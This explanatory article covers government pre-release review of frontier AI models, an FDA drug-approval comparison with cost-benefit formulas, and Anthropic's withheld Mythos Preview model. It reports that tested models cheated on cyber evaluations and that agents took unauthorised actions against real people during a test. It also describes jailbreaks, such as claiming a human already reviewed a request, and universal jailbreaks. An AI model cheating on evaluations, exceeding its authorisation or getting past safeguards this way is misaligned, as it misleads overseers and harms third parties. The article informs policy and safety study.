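# Government review of frontier AI models before release, and what restricted access costs users

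## What pre-release review is and how it came to be proposed

Pre-release review is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by or for a government before the public can use it. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The British government has tested unreleased models since around the start of 2024 and the US government since later that year, almost always by agreement with the companies that build them. In 2026 the US government also asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to hold back a launch, and used export controls to force a model from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, offline for nineteen days.

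The main dispute is whether such review should be compulsory. A model that can break into computer networks, or guide a novice towards a biological weapon, could do great damage soon after release, and the company that built it has commercial reasons to hurry. But the same model also finds software flaws for the people who fix them and does ordinary work for everyone else. Delays and blocked requests deprive all these users of some of that help.

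The word "frontier" is itself hard to define. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because nobody knows what a new model can do until someone has tested it. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Lawmakers have to specify which models need testing before the tests take place, so they often use a proxy such as the amount of computing used in training.

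### How a model reaches its users

The developer's own staff use a new model first. Some developers then give vetted people or organisations early or less restricted use, which is called trusted access. Anthropic stopped at this stage in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In a hosted release, the public can use the model through a chatbot or a programming interface, but the model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so anyone can download and run it.

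As long as a model stays on a company's servers, the company can close accounts, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. Vetting the recipients does not help much if they receive the files themselves. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and Anderljung and colleagues recount that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

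Even after a developer withdraws a hosted model, users keep the answers they have already received and can train other models on them. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used sample answers from an OpenAI model to retrain LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, though the imitation fell short of the original.

A model can also pose risks before its release. Thieves can steal it, and its developer can put it to consequential use without ever selling it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought that rules might have to cover development too.

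### Four kinds of government involvement

Public debate often runs together four different things a government can do.

| Kind of involvement | When | Must the developer take part? | Can the government keep the model from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Before release, and often after | No | No |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Before release | Yes | No |
| Licensing | Before release | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval |
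| Emergency withdrawal | After release | Yes | Yes, by ordering the model offline |

New drugs usually need a licence, and Anderljung and colleagues also cite aviation, power generation and banking as examples of licensing. A government could require a licence to release a model, to develop one, or both. Withdrawing a model in an emergency requires no advance testing, but it works only for hosted models.

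In practice, a company may volunteer for testing because it fears something worse. When the White House was considering a formal review process in May 2026, sources at leading AI companies told reporters that they were cooperating, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* gives the wish to avoid "more draconian steps" as a reason. Government testers can also have an effective veto without the legal power to block a release, because a company that released a model against their advice would have a hard time explaining itself after an accident.

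### Who does the testing, and what testers do

In the United States, pre-release review falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration reformed it under its new name in June 2025, according to NIST (2025). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks,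 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lasted days in the spring of 2026 and his successor a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. CAISI also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August Congress began to ask why. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that politics or the industry might now influence CAISI's findings. Others thought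 being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after launch. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It cannot compel developers to act on the results. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute is not a regulator and treats its tests as early warnings rather than labelling systems "safe" or "unsafe".

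Testers broadly try to find out what a model can do and how well its developer's safeguards restrict it. They measure ability by giving the model tasks, which for hacking range from short puzzles to simulated company networks. One UK AISI simulation is a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Testers also study agents, meaning models that plan and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. The AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI called itself until February 2025, also planned to study how much a model adds to what bad actors could do without it. That comparison matters more than a raw score because a model adds little risk by providing dangerous information that is already easy to find.

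Test results are best read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that measured ability changes when testers let a model use more computing power, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Testing can also cause harm. During what was meant to be a routine hacking evaluation that year, AI agents the institute was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

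### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see its underlying capabilities. Safeguards keep a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. The model is trained to refuse such tasks, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, block requests and answers they flag as dangerous. The company also monitors use for suspicious patterns over time so that it can close an account. With a hosted model, all of these safeguards run on servers the company controls, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out the classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing.

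A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also wrongly blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. The two are hard to separate because a dangerous request and a harmless one may be worded identically. For example, a security engineer and a burglar can both ask how a particular flaw works, but for different purposes. Anderljung and colleagues observed that nearly every attempt to prevent bad uses of AI also hinders good ones.

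A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Some are simple. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early work with CAISI showed users could get around the company's protections by claiming a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text, and that Anthropic then fixed both problems. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, and the AI Security Institute has reported finding one in every system it tested.

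Safeguards can still help. For certain kinds of request, the AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Good safeguards can keep most people from using a model's dangerous abilities for a while. They are much less certain to stop a determined and skilled attacker, and in February 2026 the institute published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

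### From GPT-2 to the agreements of May 2026

The practice of withholding a language model for safety became widely known in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. No government took part. The staged release gave OpenAI months to watch for problems, but it could not take back the full weights once it had published them.

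On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared that July, made the fuller argument. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues started from three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because particular skills may jump even when a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing (a point that researchers dispute). Inventive users get around safeguards. Capabilities also spread quickly through publication, imitation and theft. They argued that voluntary standards were a useful start but would probably not be enough. Licensing can prevent violations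 that a regulator with the power to fine companies would punish only afterwards.

They wrote that licensing made sense only for the most dangerous activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that a regulator without expertise could come under the industry's influence, and that regulation can strengthen established companies. The last warning is especially relevant because OpenAI's chief executive had proposed licensing to the Senate.

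The unexpected abilities of AI models are a reason to test them before release, but they are at least as good a reason to release models gradually and keep testing them afterwards. The paper notes that users keep finding new abilities, and new failures, long after a model's release. It cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do. If he is right, a few weeks of government testing will miss things too.

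President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), took a weaker approach than licensing. Issued on 30 October 2023, it directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which were broadly defined as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. A model met the definition even if it came with safeguards. Until the department set a more precise rule, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The reporting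 section gave the government no power to stop a release. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Voluntary testing outlasted it. In August 2024 the US institute had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI later renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute published posts on the two evaluations in November and December 2024, after both models were out.

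Mythos Preview brought compulsory review back into discussion. On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not to be able to block it. The next day CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

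It was doubtful that the president could compel even that much. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) reviewed the laws he might invoke, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden had relied on. The Act lets the government steer production for national defence and gather information about industry, but they found that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit neatly under any of its powers. They recommended voluntary testing two or three weeks before release, with federal help for vulnerable organisations if the tests revealed a serious threat. Their shortlist of laws did not include export controls, which the government soon used against Anthropic. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which kept review voluntary, and members of Congress have since proposed stronger powers.

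### What is in dispute

Review can prevent harm only if a test result changes what a company releases, or how. CAISI's count of 40 evaluations does not show how often that happened. The value of restricting a model also depends on the next-best model, the strongest one an attacker could use instead. If that model is nearly as good, holding the new one back prevents very little harm.

The losses from review fall on people who had nothing to do with the danger, such as a programmer whose tool disappears in the middle of a project or a hospital that could have repaired its software sooner. These losses are harder to count than cyberattacks, and nobody has to report them.

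Another question is who should decide. The company knows the model best but profits from releasing it. A testing agency may have the expertise but, like CAISI, lack money and independence. A president can act within hours, with or without good evidence, while a court would ask for evidence and take longer.

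## Drug approval as a precedent: two kinds of error and the price of delay

People who want AI developers to get permission before a release often cite American drug law, a well-documented example of licensing. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The rule keeps some harmful drugs off the market, but it also delays useful ones and discourages companies from developing others. Economists have tried to weigh these effects against each other since the 1970s.

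### How the FDA approves a drug

A company first studies a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals. These studies must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity, according to Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida. The company then applies to the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. Human trials have several phases and can involve thousands of patients. The FDA can stop a trial or order changes if the drug looks unsafe or ineffective.

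If the results are good, the company files a new drug application. It must submit all its studies and data, a proposed label and a description of how it makes the drug. According to the FDA's patient guide *Step 4*, reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application. Doctors and statisticians examine the clinical data, a pharmacologist examines the animal data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld results. The reviewers make a recommendation and a senior official decides. Before the decision, the FDA may ask for more studies or consult a committee of outside experts that includes a patient representative.

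The FDA approves a drug for a stated use in the kind of patient the company studied, and keeps monitoring the drug's risks after it reaches the market. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes a faster route, dating from 1992, for serious illnesses that have no existing treatment. It allows the agency to accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

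### Why the maker has to prove its case

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. The company had tested the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for AI.

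Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the agency did not object within a limited time, the company could go ahead. In 1962 Congress reversed that default and added a test of effectiveness, so a company had to wait until the FDA had found its drug both safe and effective. The current statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the company cannot sell the drug while it waits. The court in OpenJurist's *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* stated that the drug's sponsor bears the burden of showing safety and effectiveness.

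There are good reasons to make the manufacturer prove that a drug is safe. It knows the drug best, controls the supply and expects to profit from it, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than the government can. It also has a reason to do the tests, because it can't sell the drug without them. If the government had to prove danger instead, untested drugs would go on sale, and a company could gain by not looking for problems. The disadvantage of requiring proof of safety is that patients have to wait for it even when the drug is good.

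### What the 1962 law cost patients

The 1962 law probably would not have passed without thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, as Peltzman (1973) pointed out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Some American doctors had received the drug for experimental use, and Salvador counts 17 abnormal births in the United States. The episode is strong evidence for reviewing safety before sale and for controlling who gets a product early, but not for the law's main addition, the requirement to prove that a drug works.

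The economist Peltzman studied whether that requirement had helped patients. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, which are drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, he built a statistical model of the years 1948 to 1962, in which companies developed more drugs when sales of prescriptions and doctors' services were growing. He used it to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. British figures also suggested that the law had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

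The law might still have helped patients if the drugs it kept off the market were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so he compared new drugs' market shares one year and four years after launch. Those introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories both times, which suggests that doctors found few of them ineffective. He also checked the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, interpreting them as harshly as he could. On that reading, 16 of 80 drugs from before the law were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from after it.

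He estimated that the missing drugs cost patients $300–400 million a year in lost benefits and weaker competition cost them another $50 million. Patients saved much less by avoiding useless drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all of Americans' spending on prescription drugs.

These numbers are rough. The model rests on only 15 years of data, and the flow of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, a drop Peltzman attributed to market conditions. His calculation also leaves out drug safety. He conceded that the calculation was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though he reported that separate work on those drugs made the law look worse. Advocates of AI review worry mainly about rare disasters, so the 5–10% figure does not address that concern.

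By the mid-1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag". A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of developing a new drug at $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Development times had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major cause of the higher costs and risks, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Anderljung and colleagues had a similar worry about licensing AI.

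A later paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the FDA's accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it improved health and changed the course of the wider economy. The paper also adds a harm that Peltzman had not counted. People who cannot get an approved drug often turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless.

### Two kinds of error

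A regulator can approve a bad drug or reject a good one. With a given amount of evidence, it can make one error less often only by making the other more often. For example, an agency could avoid ever approving a bad drug by rejecting every drug, including the good ones.

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, argues that the FDA has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than failing to approve a good one. Newspapers can identify some of the victims of a bad drug and blame the agency. People who die because a good drug wasn't approved are in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. An AI testing agency could face the same incentive.

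Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. To estimate whether the FDA is too cautious, and by how much, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the percentage that would do patients the least expected harm for 25 of the deadliest diseases.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version of the paper. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which they scored at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with their disease, so they scored that error by the disease's severity, estimated from deaths and years of disability. They also counted harm from the trial itself, since volunteers may take a useless drug and each extra volunteer delays a good drug for everyone else. Assuming even odds that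 a drug works, they found the trial size and pass mark that minimised the total expected harm.

| Disease | Severity, given existing treatments | Chance of approving a useless drug that minimises expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
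| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The final version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual 2.5% threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, so critics who say the FDA is always too cautious are only partly right. The ranges depend heavily on the score for side effects, which is an average for all medical treatment; a drug as harmful as thalidomide would justify a much stricter test.

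### When review is worth the delay

The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Let p be the chance that the model causes serious harm if its developer releases it as it is. Let s be the chance that review finds and fixes the fault, H the cost of the harm, B the value to users of one day's access, and d the number of days that review adds before launch. On average, review prevents harm worth p·s·H and costs users B·d. It is worthwhile if

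p·s·H > B·d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a day's access to a model is worth $50 million, review delays release by 30 days, a dangerous model would cause $100 billion in harm, and review has a 50% chance of catching the fault. The delay costs $1.5 billion, while reviewing a dangerous model saves $50 billion on average. The expected savings therefore exceed the cost of delay if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 3%, or about one in 33.

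Only the days that review adds count towards d. If government testers work while the developer is still finishing its own tests, d may be close to zero, and review is then worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. This is a strong reason to give testers early access.

So far the formula assumes that review never stops a harmless model. Suppose it wrongly flags a fraction q of harmless models and holds each of them for w extra days. The condition becomes

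p·s·H > B·(d + (1 − p)·q·w)

If review wrongly holds one harmless model in five for an extra 60 days, the break-even p in the example rises from 3% to about 4.2%. Users would lose far more if a hold lasted until the model was obsolete. Stricter reviewers generally catch more dangerous models but also hold up more harmless ones, as stricter trials do with drugs. Better tests can reduce both errors.

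Nobody can measure p or H precisely for a new model. A drug company can count side effects among thousands of patients, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters. The formula therefore cannot settle an argument between someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1%. In the example, it implies that the first person should accept the delay and the second should not, even if they agree about everything else. B is easier to study because developers have sometimes lost access to a model suddenly, and researchers can look at what happened to the developers' work.

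### Only the difference from the next-best model counts

When a government holds back a model, most users carry on with another one, so B is only the value they cannot get from the next-best model. Similarly, H is only the harm that attackers could not do with whatever else they have. Both corrections can change the answer greatly, as these variations on the invented example show.

| Variation on the example | Break-even p |
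|---|---|
| No close substitute for users or attackers | 3% |
| Users can get 90% of the value elsewhere | 0.3% |
| Attackers can do 90% of the harm with another model | 30% |
| Both of these are true | 3% |

If everyone has a close substitute, the benefits and costs of review both become much smaller, but the break-even point stays the same. The case for review is strongest when a new model is much more dangerous than existing ones but only slightly more useful. It is weakest when attackers have a good alternative, such as a stolen model, that legitimate users cannot use.

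Hacking ability complicates this because the people who repair software want it too. B then includes the damage that defenders could have prevented with the new model. If attackers already have something nearly as good, a month's delay gives them another month to attack unrepaired systems.

Montazerhodjat and Lo made the same kind of comparison for drugs, since their severity scores reflect the treatments patients already have. They attributed the large gap between cirrhosis and prostate cancer to the lack of an effective treatment for cirrhosis. For AI, the next-best model keeps changing. If a rival releases an equally capable model ten days into a thirty-day hold, the remaining twenty days prevent little harm, though they still hurt customers who cannot easily switch.

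### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Salvador thinks approval could work for AI because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, they build their models in similar stages, and they know far more about them than the government does. Salvador's *Certified Safe* bases most of its design on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model that used more than a set amount of computing. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each. The model could go on the market once it had met them all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a somewhat similar system in which regulators could demand more tests or stronger safeguards before they authorised a release.

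That list of requirements would be hard to write because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. A drug application makes a specific claim, such as that a pill lowers blood pressure in adults, and a trial can test it by comparing the pill with a placebo. Salvador includes both writing the list and designing reliable experiments among five major challenges.

Attackers also make AI models harder to test than drugs. Drug side effects usually occur without anyone trying to cause them, so a trial with several thousand patients is a fair guide to the effects on the next million. A model can behave well with a million ordinary users and then fail when one skilled person finds a jailbreak and shares it. The victims may be people who never used the model, whereas a drug mostly harms those who take it.

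Peltzman's findings only partly apply to AI. He studied a rule that made companies prove their drugs worked, while most proposals for AI review are about danger. Users can find out for themselves whether a chatbot is useful. But he also found that the cost of producing evidence had discouraged good drugs along with bad ones. He thought an arbitrary limit on the number of new drugs would probably have produced much the same data. An AI regulator that demanded expensive tests with little bearing on real danger could have a similar effect.

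Another difference is that AI companies replace their models within months, whereas doctors may prescribe a drug for decades. An FDA review of 6 to 10 months is short compared with those decades and with the years it takes to develop a drug. In the invented example, a 300-day review would be worthwhile only if p were above 30%, and the model might be out of date by the end of it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider approval a sound policy for dangerous AI, but they warn that administrative procedure may be too slow. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law first.

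On the other hand, a hosted model is much easier to withdraw than a drug. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons of Massengill's medicine. A company can switch off a hosted model almost at once, which limits H as long as someone notices the harm in time. This makes long reviews harder to justify for hosted models than for open-weight models.

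The reasons for putting the burden of proof on drug makers also apply to AI developers, who have the model, the staff and the computing power to test it. However, no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, and a law that required this would amount to a ban. A more practical law could set a narrower burden, requiring the developer to show that its model, with safeguards in place, helps attackers little more than the next-best model does on a few named tasks, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network.

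Lawmakers could also limit the delay by letting a release go ahead unless the regulator objected by a deadline, as drug law did between 1938 and 1962. But if the regulator was short of staff, a dangerous model could reach the public before anyone had finished testing it.

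## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. No American law required the company to delay release. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, organisations that maintain important software would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Some details about the model had leaked in March. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft blog post warned of coming models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

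Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

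Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability came from its skill at writing and understanding code. Anthropic therefore also withheld from the public what it described as the best coding model yet. The company hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first.

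### What the model could do

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break in. Within weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

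Anthropic picked those examples, so outside tests are a better guide. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British institute AISI, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network was small and weakly defended, with nobody watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended system.

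In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

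Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI explained such results by noting that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received, and that some benchmarks were too easy for both models to show a gap.

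The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners. They received five reports from Mythos Preview, only one of which described a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

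Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. The model could often check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it, which saved people time. If that is right, outsiders with older models could still do much of the searching. They mainly lacked the ability to turn flaws into attacks, which is more useful to attackers than to defenders.

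### Why defenders might need to go first

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Defenders are also slower, because after someone finds a flaw, the developer has to confirm it, write a fix and test it, and then users have to install it. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix comes out, so that users have time to update.

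A fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. People who put off an update for a month would be in much more danger if anyone could use such a model without restrictions.

A simple calculation shows what a head start can do. Let D be the number of days defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed, and let A be the number of days attackers need to find it and write an exploit. If both sides get the model on the same day, users are exposed for D − A days. If defenders get it h days earlier, users are exposed for only

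D − A − h

days, or not at all if h is larger than D − A.

Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If the search takes almost no time, adding the customary 45 days for installation makes D about 59 days. If attackers need one day, a head start of 58 days would be enough. The public waited 63 days, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn attributed the timing to greater confidence in those safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

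By this estimate, the head start was just long enough to fix a flaw that a developer learned about on the first day. It was too short for a flaw that spent two months in a queue, unless Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from using the model to find it. Two weeks is probably an underestimate, because developers had not yet fixed most of the bugs.

Anthropic expects models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as defenders can check their code before they release it. The argument for giving defenders a head start applies to the period before then, when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

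### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic said on 22 May, in a first progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 using Opus 4.6.

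Mozilla's result is the best single piece of evidence for the head start, because the company both found and fixed the flaws. It is hard to say how typical Mozilla was. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly, so outsiders cannot count those fixes.

Much more is public about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list, records the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives November's.

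| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

After seven months, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and fewer than one in fifty of the possible flaws it had found. These figures, from November, cover all of Anthropic's models, so Mythos Preview accounts for only part of them. Users also remain exposed to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

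The delay came mostly from a shortage of people. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, though 94% of those were real. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale. For many organisations, the quickest gains did not depend on access to Mythos Preview.

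The security company VulnCheck gives a lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That number comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, which Anthropic updates rarely and in bulk. In September the ledger listed 202 fixes while the dashboard listed 421. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, took this mismatch as a sign of poor record-keeping. Over the next two months the dashboard's total rose by about 200 and the ledger's by 15, so the ledger probably understates the progress. Even the dashboard's total is small compared with the backlog.

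Garrity also compared the severity ratings of flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Totals based on the model's own ratings, such as the 6,202 serious open-source flaws Anthropic announced in May, should therefore be revised down substantially.

By November, about 1,650 of Anthropic's findings had turned out to be duplicates, up from two in early September. If other researchers are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for review, attackers may be finding them too, a worry VulnCheck raised in June. So far, VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the restriction had worked, since the point was to fix these flaws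 before attackers could use them.

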